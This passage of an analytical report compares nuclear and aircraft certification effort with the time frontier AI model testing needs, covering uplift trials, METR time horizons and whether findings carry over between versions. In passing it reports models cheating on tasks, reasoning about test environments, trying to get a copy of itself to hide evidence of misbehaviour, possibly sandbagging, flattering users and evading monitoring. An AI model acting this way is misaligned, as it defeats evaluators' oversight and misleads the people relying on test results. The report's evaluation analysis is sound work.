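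The NRC's *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2025) gives staff hours for six completed design certifications, which allows a direct check of the fee method. The hours range from 108,000 to 257,104, with an average of 179,395, and exclude contractors and work before the application. The NRC doesn't name the designs, but the ESBWR estimate falls near the top of the range, as expected for the most expensive design the agency had certified by 2015. The fee method seems good enough for a rough figure.

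Estimating reviewer hours from fees will work less well for future reviews. Under a 2024 law, developers of advanced reactors pay a reduced hourly rate. The NRC (2026) announced in June that this rate would be $154, compared with the standard $337, and that it would also put fixed caps on its fees. At the reduced rate, NuScale's $11 million would have bought about 71,000 hours instead of 43,000.

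### Faster reviews with nearly the same effort

The average certification took about 126 working years of staff time, at 1,420 hours a year. Spread over the NRC's 42-month goal for a safety review, that equals 36 people working full-time.

Some recent NRC reviews took much less time than planned without a proportional drop in resources. The NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies* reports that the safety review for TerraPower's Kemmerer plant, a sodium-cooled reactor, took 18 months instead of the planned 27. The agency used only 11 percent less than its resource estimate, so it must have used about a third more resources per month than planned. For Hermes 2, a Kairos Power reactor project, staff could reuse environmental work from an earlier Kairos review, and the review took 29 percent less time and 43 percent fewer resources.

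Both were applications for permission to build, which is a different approval from design certification. The NRC also measured the savings against its own forecasts, so some of the savings may come from forecasts that were too high. Even so, the Kemmerer review is decent evidence that an agency can shorten a review by a third and still do most of the work.

### 43,000 hours in 20 business days

Fitting NuScale's 43,000 hours into the EU code's 20 business days would take about 270 reviewers working eight hours a day, or about 390 working the five and a half hours a day that NRC staff average over a year. The NRC spread those hours over eight years of talks, the equivalent of fewer than four full-time staff. Its 2015 budget for the whole APR1400 review included 19 full-time staff.

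Even with 270 qualified people, the review would fail. They would first have to learn the design from a 12,000-page application. If each reviewer needed four of the 20 days to read the relevant parts and the rules that apply to them, the NRC would need about 340 people to do the same amount of reviewing. The few who already knew the reactor would spend much of the first week answering colleagues' questions.

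The chapters also depend on each other. NuScale's reactor needs no electric power for its safety systems, and the NRC concluded in 2022 that staff could not review the electric power chapter in the usual way until they had finished several others, including those on controls and accidents. In a 20-day review, the electrical engineers would be waiting for the accident analysts, who would probably be waiting for NuScale. The company wanted 60 days for each written answer, so the answer to a question sent on the first day could arrive a month after the review ended.

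A shortage of specialists can also lengthen a review. If five percent of the work needed a skill that only two people at the agency had, those 2,150 hours would take the pair 134 working days, and the other 268 reviewers couldn't help. The NRC had a shortage of this kind after the Fukushima accident in 2011. By 2015, 137 licensing actions and reviews had taken more than a year, and the NRC attributed some of the delays to Fukushima work that needed the same critical skills.

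After the NuScale review, NRC staff recommended a smaller team for the next new design. The team would bring together specialists in the novel and riskiest features before the application arrived, and would track how a change in one area affected the others. The staff also wanted the same reviewers to stay on a project to the end.

### A one-week model test

A hypothetical team of ten testers working eight hours a day for five days would spend 400 hours reviewing a frontier model. The average NRC certification took about 450 times as many hours, and the FAA's reported 110,000 hours on the 737 MAX are 275 times as many. With five testers, the NRC ratio would be about 900, and with 20 it would be about 220. The comparison therefore supports only a rough conclusion, that the NRC spends hundreds of times as many hours on a reactor design as a team of this size could spend on a model in a week.

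The gap in calendar time is a little smaller, because 42 months is about 180 weeks. Adding testers could narrow the gap in hours without extending the review. Forty testers would supply 1,600 hours in the same week, if the work could be divided cleanly among them.

An NRC review covers everything from earthquakes to the chemistry of cooling water, while a model test may cover one kind of misuse, so the gap in hours doesn't mean that testers should spend hundreds of times longer on a model. The hours also leave out the companies' own work. NuScale spent 2 million hours before it applied, about 47 for every hour it bought from the NRC. The 400 hours likewise exclude the developer's own tests, so a developer that tested its model thoroughly and one that barely tested it would look the same on this measure.

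### What the hours leave out

Reviewer hours don't measure how much access the reviewers had. Testers with only the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol might have spent ten times as long as METR did and still missed what METR could see in the model's raw reasoning.

Reviewer hours do not measure skill. The NRC applies a single hourly rate to all its professional staff, so an hour from a new employee costs the applicant as much as an hour from the agency's best accident analyst. When reviewers changed partway through the ESBWR review, their replacements had to catch up, which added hours without making the review deeper.

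Reviewer hours barely count automated work. A computer can run hundreds of hacking challenges overnight without adding any hours to the total, while a person reading the transcripts the next day adds eight. The same problem is starting to affect the NRC. In December 2025 the NRC said that it was testing a generative AI tool on an application for a uranium enrichment plant, and that staff were using a chatbot to look up precedents and compare documents. Hours will fall if the tools work well and reviews stay as good as before, but they will also fall if staff trust the tools too much, and nobody can tell from the total which has happened.

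### Hours spent on minor points

The nuclear industry complains mainly about how review hours are spent. NEI argued in 2018 that NRC staff asked for too much detail, reopened matters the agency had already approved, and requested information that other rules already covered. NEI said this harmed safety as well as raising costs, because it took engineers on both sides away from more important problems.

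The NRC had already tried asking fewer questions, and this did not make reviews cheaper. By November 2017 it had asked NuScale 1,111 questions, far fewer than the company had expected at that stage. But by the end of February 2018, 14 months into the review, NuScale had paid about $28 million, and the NRC's original forecast of $40 million in total no longer looked plausible. Some of the effort had probably moved into audits, which the question count excludes. The NRC did not track audit costs separately, so nobody could tell how much.

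The NRC partly agreed with the complaint. Its staff wrote in 2022 that reviewers "were not always aware of the risk significance of their review" to the whole design, and that some areas may have received more effort than their risk justified. The agency also could not clearly connect its internal estimates of effort to the safety importance of each part. But it attributed much of the extra work to NuScale's late design changes and test results. The NRC's *Counting the Costs on Advanced Reactor Reviews* (2015) had already warned that incomplete information from applicants would very likely raise the cost of a review.

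The suspended US EPR review supports the NRC on this. Judging by its fees, the review took more than 300,000 hours, more than any completed certification on the agency's list. Staff spent many of those hours rechecking chapters that AREVA had revised, so the total is a poor guide to how well they had checked the reactor.

NEI later proposed a target of less than two years and less than $10 million for a review. At the NRC's 2024 rate of $317 an hour, $10 million pays for about 31,500 hours, fewer than the agency spent on NuScale before the company applied. The NRC did not adopt the target, saying that costs would vary with the design and the quality of the application. The target looks far too low for a first-of-its-kind reactor, though it might suit a close copy of a certified one.

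The work of the ACRS, the NRC's independent advisory committee, provides a better argument for NEI's side. In its NuScale review, the committee agreed to hear briefings only on the riskier topics instead of on every chapter, so it held fewer meetings on the minor ones. It still found the main boron problem, which the staff's much longer review had missed. In a 2021 letter to the NRC, NuScale still called the committee's approach "unnecessarily broad and burdensome".

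Reviewers can cut the hours they spend on minor points only if they know which points are minor. They learn much of this from the applicant's own risk assessment, which they are also supposed to check. NuScale and the NRC were still arguing over the risk information while the rest of the review went on. If the NRC had accepted NuScale's early claim about diluted water and moved its reviewers to other work, the review would have looked more efficient, but the flaw would probably have stayed in the design.

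## Which parts of a frontier risk assessment take time whatever the staffing

A tester with enough computers can run a thousand automated tests on a new model in about a day. To find out whether the model helps beginners do laboratory work, researchers have to watch beginners working in a laboratory. The largest published trial of this kind lasted eight weeks, and a bigger staff would not have shortened it. Extra people do speed up some other work, such as elicitation, up to a point.

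| Part of an assessment | What shortens it | What limits the saving |
|---|---|---|
| Automated question sets and hacking challenges | Money and computers | Breakdowns, and the longest single run |
| Elicitation | More skilled people, in part | Each attempt depends on what the last one revealed |
| Attacks on safeguards | More skilled people, in part | Every fix by the developer calls for new attacks |
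| Reading transcripts | More skilled people, in part | Readers have to agree on how to score odd cases |
| Human uplift studies | Almost nothing | People learn and cells grow at their own pace |
| Timing people on long tasks | Almost nothing, for any one task | A 40-hour task takes a person a working week |
| New experiments on behaviour | Very little | Testers must design, check and rerun them in that order |
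| Repair and retest | The developer's staff, in part | Testers have to wait for the new version |
| Finding harms that appear in use | Nothing before release | The faults depend on what users ask for |

### Work that computers and people can speed up

A time-horizon measurement takes about 1,000 runs, with six attempts at each task, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The runs could in theory finish in about a day, but the whole measurement typically takes at least one to two weeks because the software breaks or a task turns out to be faulty, and staff have to restart some runs.

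More computers would not shorten the rest of that time. Before the main runs, METR gets its access to the model working, tries the model on a small, separate set of tasks and chooses a harness. Afterwards it searches the runs for cheating, partly with keyword searches and other AI models, and several people check the suspicious runs and decide how to score them. When METR tested GPT-5, an AI review of the model's reasoning found many cases of cheating and helped staff conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. Such reviews save a lot of reading, but people still have to judge the runs they flag.

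Extra people can speed up elicitation by trying several harnesses at once, but they may still miss the best one. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, with the benchmark's neutral harness. With a harness that rival developers cannot use, it scored 99.9 percent, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. A tester with only the neutral harness could have spent weeks trying to close that gap, while a developer could close it in a day by sharing the better harness.

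The choice of testing software does not always matter much. METR (2026) moved its task suite to different software in January and compared five models on the same tasks. Two scored significantly worse on the new software. One was o3, whose time horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78, a drop well within the margin of error.

Extra people probably help most with attacks on safeguards, because ten attackers can try ten approaches at once. But if the developer blocks an approach that works, the attackers have to start again on the new version.

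### Eight weeks in a laboratory

A human uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest one so far in a physical laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. A statistician randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI tools. The models ran without their usual safety classifiers.

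The participants worked alone, with harmless materials, on five tasks that together imitate the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent).

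The models seemed to help with parts of the work. In the cell task, 69 percent of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55 percent of those without, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The group with models also succeeded about six days earlier on average, and more of its members than of the other group's reached each of 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Both groups still rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

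Too few people finished the core tasks for the trial to settle the question. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. They calculated afterwards that they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Pooling all five tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is decent evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

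Participants attended 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025. Eight-hour days would have fitted the same 156 hours into 20 working days, but would have needed more laboratory space, since separate groups worked mornings and afternoons. The cells would not have grown faster, though, and participants had to keep them alive before they could start on the virus. Beginners who failed also needed time to try again. Recruiting more people would have made the result more precise but would not have produced it sooner. Hong and colleagues suggested that future trials might need larger pilot studies or more weeks.

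The available models changed during the trial. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, so participants had it for only the last 12 sessions, and they had Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last five. Hong and colleagues published their results on 18 February 2026, 180 days after the final session. By then Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and the paper cites the Opus 4.6 system card. The researchers warned that their results might not be a suitable worst-case estimate for frontier models.

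Researchers can test beginners more cheaply with computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners with access to models got more than 17 percent of answers right, against about 5 percent for those with only the internet. The paper reports that the first group was 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and their accuracy was between three and four times as high. The two groups scored about the same on one benchmark of long-form virology problems.

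The two studies used different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but a developer relying on the computer study would have expected a much bigger effect in the laboratory than Hong and colleagues found. That mistake would at least have made the developer more cautious. If a computer study made a dangerous model look harmless, it would probably take a laboratory trial to discover this.

### Long tasks

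Before testers can say that a model completes 20-hour tasks, they need to know which tasks take a person 20 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of only the people who succeed. A 40-hour task takes each person a working week, and adding people allows more attempts at once but doesn't make each attempt shorter.

Testers also have to run each task several times, because a model that succeeds once may fail on the next attempt. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and gave mixed results on the rest.

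In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. The new suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five and relied on estimates for the other 26. METR also removed 15 tasks from the old suite and revised 53. These tasks generally had confusing instructions or faulty scoring, or made it too easy for a model to cheat.

When a test suite has few long tasks, a handful of disputed runs can change the result a lot. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated. Excluding those runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Even the standard method gave a range of 5 to 40 hours, and METR considers its suite unreliable above 16 hours.

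More runs of the same tasks would not have solved this if the model kept cheating. METR would have had to close the loopholes or write new tasks and start again. It believes the wording of prompts and task instructions also affects how often a model cheats, so the first fix might fail.

METR added the warning about 16 hours to its website on 8 May 2026. Its next capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks frontier models can complete was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, task length would have more than tripled between May and November.

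METR has limited staff and could probably have released longer tasks sooner with more people. But a tester who finds on day three of a one-week window that the tasks are too short cannot replace them in time.

### New experiments on behaviour

Apollo's trouble with Opus 4.6 shows that behaviour tests can stop working from one model to the next.

Suppose testers want to know whether a new model lies to its user about work it has failed to do. They write a scenario in which the model is likely to fail and has something to gain by hiding it, run it a few dozen times, and read the results. The model may have misunderstood the instructions, so that its false statement was an honest mistake, or it may have remarked that the files looked artificial. In either case, the testers rewrite the scenario and try again. Once it works, they vary the wording to check that the result does not depend on one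 phrase, and run the scenario on an older model to see whether the new one lies unusually often.

A second team could work on a different scenario in the meantime, but it could not write the third draft of this scenario until someone had read the results of the second draft.

Computers speed up the final step. If a model lies in one conversation out of 1,000, testers need about 3,000 conversations for a 95 percent chance of seeing it lie at least once, and they can generate those overnight. But the conversations are useless if the model detects that the scenario is a test.

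METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI had also reported incidents to METR, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR still concentrated its testing on what the model could do, because it thinks that current models' limited abilities are the more important barrier to a catastrophic loss of control. That was a reasonable use of a short testing period, but it postponed the slower kind of test, which METR expects to become more important as models improve.

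### Repairs and faults that users find

If testers find a serious problem, the developer has to fix it and the testers have to test again. A fix that involves retraining can change other behaviour too, so the retest has to cover more than the original fault.

There is no good public figure for how long it takes to fix a safety problem in a frontier model. OpenAI abandoned the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, Live Science reported. It had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November 2026, but it is unclear whether that model is a repaired version of 6.1. The FAA approved the 787 battery fix about two months after Boeing proposed it, but that is a poor guide to how long a software fix takes.

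Other faults appear only when people use the product. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi described mostly negative reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra from users who found it brilliant at hard problems but poor at working out what they wanted. He also complained that its responses were geared to satisfying automated graders and that it often did more than the user had asked. This is weak evidence, and many of the complaints are about quality more than safety. But testers with a few dozen scenarios could easily miss such faults, because they depend on what thousands of people ask for. If a fault appears once in a million conversations, a tester who runs 10,000 has about a 1 percent chance of seeing it.

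### A critical path for one model

Suppose a developer gives an outside team a finished model and all the access the team wants. The team has as many testers and computers as it can use, so staffing never delays the work. The team's existing behaviour tests prove unreliable on this model, a new experiment reveals a serious problem, and the developer fixes it. All durations in the table are in working days.

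| Step | What it waits for | Length | Days | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing behaviour tests | Access | 3 | 1–3 | Sourced: UK AISI's time with Opus 4.6 |
| Time-horizon measurement | Access | 5 | 1–5 | Sourced: low end of METR's one to two weeks |
| Design of a new behaviour experiment | Existing behaviour tests | 10 | 4–13 | Assumed |
| Pilot runs and corrections | The design | 3 | 14–16 | Assumed |
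| Full runs and reading | The corrected experiment | 3 | 17–19 | Assumed |
| Repair by the developer | The finding | 10 | 20–29 | Assumed |
| Retest, including a new time-horizon measurement | The repaired model | 5 | 30–34 | Sourced: low end of METR's one to two weeks |
| Final report | The retest | 2 | 35–36 | Assumed |
| Laboratory uplift trial, if included | Access, with participants ready | 39 | 1–39 | Sourced: Hong and colleagues |
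| Analysis of the trial | The last session | 10 | 40–49 | Assumed |

Without the laboratory trial, the assessment takes 36 working days, or just over seven weeks. In the formula from the section on reviewer hours, C is 26 days and W is the ten-day wait for the repair. With the trial, the final report cannot be ready before day 51, even if recruitment finishes before the model arrives and the analysis takes two weeks instead of the months that Hong and colleagues needed to publish.

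In a seven-day window, which has five working days, the team would finish the existing behaviour tests and the time-horizon measurement and be two days into designing the new experiment. Testers have managed about this much in a week.

The EU code's 20 business days would be long enough to find the problem but would leave the developer only one day to work on it. The American order's 30 calendar days usually contain 20 to 22 working days, so they would allow at most two more days of repair. Neither period leaves time for the retest. If the new experiment found nothing serious, the team could skip the repair and retest and finish on working day 21, which is within most 30-day windows but one day past the EU period.

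The assumed steps, whose lengths are guesses, account for 28 of the path's 36 days. The longest two are designing the new experiment and the developer's repair. If all the assumed steps took half as long, the path would take 22 days, which would fit only the most favourable 30-day window. A team with a good experiment ready in advance could save more than that, but only because it had started earlier.

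### AI agents as testers

AI agents might shorten the assumed steps even if no one starts them earlier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finish the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that researchers can now build some experimental tools in a day instead of several.

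If those rates keep rising, pilot runs and some repairs should get quicker. But success varies a lot by type of work. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent at writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar reported that agents still have trouble planning experiments, and work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct. A tester who has to check everything an agent does may save little time.

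Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that agents can reliably do only much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest. He calculates that they reach 80 percent success only on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after allowing for ambiguous or impossible tasks, and nine minutes at Google. On METR's benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview reached the same success rate on four-hour tasks. Part of the gap arises because METR's times are for skilled people who are new to a project, and they need much longer than someone who knows it well. Naam's figures are his own adjustments of company data, but they are a more useful guide to an agent's work on a new experiment than its score on well-defined programming tasks.

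Agents are currently weakest at the step that matters most in the worked example. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A plausible reason is that developers train models most effectively on work that a computer can check, such as code and mathematics. No program can check whether a deception experiment is convincing. Agents could improve quickly, and a single study is weak evidence. Even if they did improve, a model might still tamper with its own tests.

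Even if agents halved the time for every assumed step, the path would take the 22 days already calculated, and the laboratory trial would still need 39 sessions.

Agents also help developers build the next model faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that AI was substantially speeding up Anthropic's research. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarised METR's estimate as roughly twice the rate of progress between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Naam, economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think higher spending explains much of the acceleration.

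The assessment took METR's staff a few months, according to a colleague whom Zvi quotes. Hong and colleagues' participants received two new models in eight weeks. If developers start releasing models twice as often, a laboratory trial of the same length will span about twice as many releases.

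## How long an approval lasts and what carries over to the next version

The NRC's certification of a reactor design now lasts 40 years, while OpenAI took GPT-5.5 out of ChatGPT less than six months after releasing it. A long review is easier to justify if many products rely on the result for many years. Accountants call this way of spreading a cost amortisation. For reviewer hours, the calculation is:

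A = H ÷ (U × L)

A is the reviewer hours per unit per year of use, H is the total hours spent on the approval, U is the number of units that rely on it, and L is the average number of years each unit stays in use.

| Product | H | U | L | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP1000 reactor | 170,000, estimated from fees | 2 in the United States | 40, the length of a first operating licence | About 2,100 |
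| Boeing 787 | 200,000, the FAA's rough total | 1,000, a little below the number delivered | 25, assumed | 8 |
| Frontier model | 400, for a hypothetical week with ten testers | 1 | 0.48, GPT-5.5's time in ChatGPT | About 830 |

The AP1000 review took about 425 times as many reviewer hours as the model test, but only two and a half times as many per year of use. Only two American plants share the AP1000's review hours. If 20 did, the review would come to about 210 hours per year of use, a quarter of the model's figure. One model can serve millions of people at once, though, so the last column doesn't show how well reviewers checked each product.

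The average NRC certification takes about 179,000 hours, which would cost $60 million at the agency's standard 2026 rate. That is six times CAISI's annual allocation. A developer that replaced its main model as quickly as OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 would need a review of that size about twice a year, which would take roughly 265 full-time reviewers.

### Reactor designs that nobody built

When the NRC introduced design certification in 1989, it set a term of 15 years. According to the NRC's *Revising the Duration of Design Certifications* (2025), this was meant to give engineers time to gain experience running a design before the approval expired or came up for renewal. Companies took longer than that to build the plants. The NRC certified the AP1000 in January 2006, and the first American AP1000, Vogtle 3 in Georgia, began commercial operation in July 2023. The certificate would have expired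 before then, but the NRC (2021) extended it by five years and updated the design to include changes from Westinghouse.

The 2025 rule extended the 15-year term to 40 years for both new and existing certificates, and it allows renewals of up to 40 years. The AP1000's approval now runs to 2046, according to World Nuclear News' *Westinghouse welcomes NRC's licensing extension*. The NRC estimated that the change would save the agency and the industry $56.7 million over 65 years, mostly by avoiding renewals.

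The NRC argues that the longer term will not reduce safety, because it can still change a certified design when public safety requires it, or order changes at a particular plant. That seems mostly right, since a renewal review had little new to examine if nobody had yet run the reactor. But renewal did force another look at the design by a fixed date. With a 40-year term, the NRC will more often have to notice a problem before it looks again. The term also matters to the public, because questions settled in certification are normally closed to further review and hearings when a company applies to build the plant.

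Of the seven reactor designs the NRC has certified, only the AP1000 has been built in the United States, with two reactors at Vogtle. The NRC also licensed two AP1000s at the Summer site in South Carolina, but their owners abandoned them in 2017. The certificates for the System 80+ and the AP600 have expired because nobody applied in time to renew them. The other four designs are still certified. The AP1000s built in China needed approval from Chinese regulators.

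The six certifications for which the NRC has published staff hours took a total of about 1.08 million hours. No company has yet built a certified design many times in the United States, although the usual argument for reviewing a design separately is that the company pays for the review once and can then build many reactors.

### Aircraft types and their derivatives

An FAA type certificate has no fixed term. It stays in force until the holder surrenders it, or the FAA suspends it, revokes it or sets an end date. The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967 and approved its latest version, the MAX 10, in October 2026.

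Manufacturers keep a type on sale for that long by developing derivatives, which the FAA approves as changes to the existing certificate. If a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate almost the whole aircraft again, the manufacturer must apply for a new certificate. Otherwise, under section 21.101 of the FAA's certification rules, the changed parts and any parts the change affects must normally meet the rules in force when the manufacturer applies for the change.

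The three main exceptions let a manufacturer use older rules if the FAA finds that the change is not significant, for parts that the change does not affect, or where meeting the newest rule would add little safety or be impractical. A change counts as significant if the aircraft no longer has the same general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold.

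If a manufacturer lengthens a 30-year-old airliner and fits heavier engines, the engine mounts and the parts of the wing that carry the extra load would normally have to meet today's rules. The unchanged cockpit windows could stay under the old ones. This saves a lot of work that would add little to safety, but it also gives the manufacturer a reason to argue that a change is not significant and affects few other parts.

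The FAA reported spending a little over half as many hours on the 737 MAX, a derivative, as on the 787. The 787 also used much more new technology, so not all of the difference comes from reuse.

### How long a model stays in use

No government approves a frontier model for a fixed term, so a tester's findings apply only as long as people use the version the tester examined. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into an index of models' capabilities. The top-ranked model changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for 352 days before that. Some of the later changes came from score differences within the margin of error, and Epoch says that counting only statistically significant ones would make several leads moderately longer.

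The 36-day critical path worked out earlier would also take roughly seven weeks, but a model can stay in use long after it loses the lead. The table gives dates for some OpenAI models. The API is the service other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own software.

| Model | Released | Left ChatGPT | Days in ChatGPT | API shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 26 August 2026 | 497 | 11 December 2026 |
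| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 13 February 2026 | 190 | 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 11 March 2026 | 118 | 1 April 2027 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 14 October 2026 | 174 | None announced |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 23 December 2026 (planned) | 167 | None announced |

The release dates come from Epoch's data, except for GPT-5.6 Sol's, which comes from Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a collection of OpenAI's announcements. The ChatGPT dates for o3, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from the same source. OpenAI publishes the API shutdown dates.

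GPT-5 led Epoch's index for 61 days, stayed in ChatGPT for 190 and is due to spend 491 in the API. If L in the amortisation formula includes time in the API, the 400 hours of testing come to about 300 hours per year of use. The longest period matters most for safety, because a dangerous ability remains available as long as customers can reach the model by any route. A developer that publishes its model's files, as DeepSeek does, can't retire the model.

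User demand can also keep an old model available. OpenAI (2026) said it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT but brought it back because some paying customers preferred it and wanted more time to switch. It removed the model again in February 2026, 21 months after launch.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down most models in its API, unless safety or compliance requires a faster shutdown. It advises customers to run typical requests through both the old model and its replacement before switching. In effect, businesses that built software on GPT-5 have to do their own small review of the next model.

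### What the AP1000 inherited from the AP600

A review can still be useful if nobody builds the design, because its findings may carry over to a later one. The APR1400 was based on the System 80+, and the AP1000 on the AP600. Certification took 90 months for the AP600 and 46 for the AP1000, and nearly all of the difference came from a shorter safety review.

Before submitting its AP1000 application, Westinghouse asked the NRC which conclusions from the AP600 review would still hold for the larger reactor. It asked about the AP600's experiments, accident-analysis programs, exemptions from NRC rules and criteria for unfinished parts of the design. NRC staff spent several months deciding what they could reuse and concluded, for example, that the analysis of how cooling water would behave needed more work. The AP1000 produces almost twice as much electricity from a longer reactor vessel with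 more fuel, so evidence about cooling the smaller core did not automatically apply. The NRC then assigned reviewers who had worked on the AP600 where it could, and they used the earlier review's findings when writing the new safety evaluation.

Reuse probably saved years on the first certificate, but those 46 months overstate the saving because some of the work was left to an amendment. At about the time the NRC certified the AP1000, Westinghouse told the staff that it planned to ask for an amendment to fill in details it had left for later, make corrections and allow the plant to stand on soft soil as well as hard rock. The NRC approved the amended design in December 2011, 117 months after the original application. In 2017 prices, fees for the AP1000 with its amendment were $55.4 million, compared with $41 million for the AP600.

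NuScale's second design, the US460, also got through review faster than its first, the US600. The US460 has six modules of 77 megawatts each, fewer and larger than the US600's. NuScale finished submitting the application at the end of 2022, and the NRC approved the design in May 2025, two months ahead of schedule, according to the NRC's *NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval Application Review*. That took about 29 months, compared with 44 from application to final safety evaluation for the US600. NuScale submitted the US460 application in stages, and the 29 months are counted from the last one, which makes the review look a little shorter.

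The US460 review also had four phases instead of six, and the ACRS had one review phase instead of two. It is hard to tell how much of the 15-month saving came from reuse and how much from the missing phases. The committee had found the main boron problem in the US600 during its second review phase. Dropping that phase was probably less risky for the US460, because the committee already knew which parts of NuScale's design had caused trouble.

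### What one model's review could give the next

Findings about the developer's security should carry over best. Training a new model doesn't by itself change who can access the company's model files, or the locks and software that protect them. The FAA similarly approves a factory through a production certificate, separate from its approval of the aircraft's design. But a more capable model is more attractive to thieves, so security that was good enough for the old model may not be for the new one.

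Test suites and the scores of earlier models also carry over, which partly explains how UK AISI managed to test Opus 4.6 in three working days. But the tests become less useful over time, as METR's long tasks and Apollo's behaviour tests did.

Only some safeguards carry over to the next version. Developers can reuse a filter that screens requests before they reach the model, and a list of past attacks on the filter gives testers somewhere to start. The model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests comes from training, so testers have to check it again after more training.

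The arguments in a safety assessment are the hardest part to reuse. A developer may argue that a model is safe because it is too weak to do serious damage, but that can stop being true with the next model, even if the company changes nothing else. An argument that monitoring would catch misbehaviour lasts longer, but only if the new model has not learned to avoid the monitoring.

Evidence that a model is dangerous usually carries over to the next version better than evidence that it is safe. If testers find that a model can carry out a cyberattack, the developer should assume that a stronger successor can too, but a failed attempt is little evidence about what the successor can do. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial of mid-2025 models therefore offers little reassurance about the models of late 2026. If it had clearly found that the older models helped beginners, that would still be a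 reason for caution.

The EU code's exemption for "similarly safe" models is a kind of reuse, but two models with similar benchmark scores may respond differently to attempts to get past their safeguards.

### When a change is bigger than it looks

Version numbers are a poor guide to how much a model has changed. On Epoch AI's index, Anthropic's Opus 4.1 scored 1.2 points higher than Opus 4, while Opus 4.6 scored 5.9 points higher than Opus 4.5, released 73 days earlier. GPT-5.1 scored almost the same as GPT-5, but GPT-5.2, released 28 days later, scored 3.9 points higher. These differences are rough, because the margins of error overlap in every pair. A rule that exempted "point" releases from testing would have exempted Opus 4.6, which Apollo had trouble testing.

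A model can also change while keeping its name. According to Releasebot, OpenAI updated GPT-6 on 29 October 2026 for people using the free and cheapest versions of ChatGPT, to make its answers shorter and less flattering. The main GPT-6 for Plus and Pro customers did not change, so people on different plans had different versions under one name. In *Why did 5.5 Medium switch to 5.6 Sol?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer called ShaggyBeats complained about getting no warning of a switch to a new model. A reply confirmed that ChatGPT's "Medium" setting now ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

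Most style changes are probably harmless, but developers can misjudge them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model overly flattering. A hacking test before and after that update might have shown no difference.

Changes to aircraft designs can also get too little scrutiny, and the 737 MAX is the best-known example. But under the FAA's rule, changed parts must meet current requirements unless the manufacturer justifies an exception. In the AP1000 review, NRC staff decided which earlier findings they could rely on. With a frontier model, the developer usually decides whether an update needs more outside testing, and testers may not know that the model has been updated.

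A developer could tell its testers about every change to a model they had examined and let them rerun a short, fixed set of tests each time. This would take much less work than a new review, but it would catch only the kinds of change that the tests measure. Testers would therefore still need to review the whole model from time to time, including after a long run of updates that each seemed too small to matter.

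## Starting the review before the application

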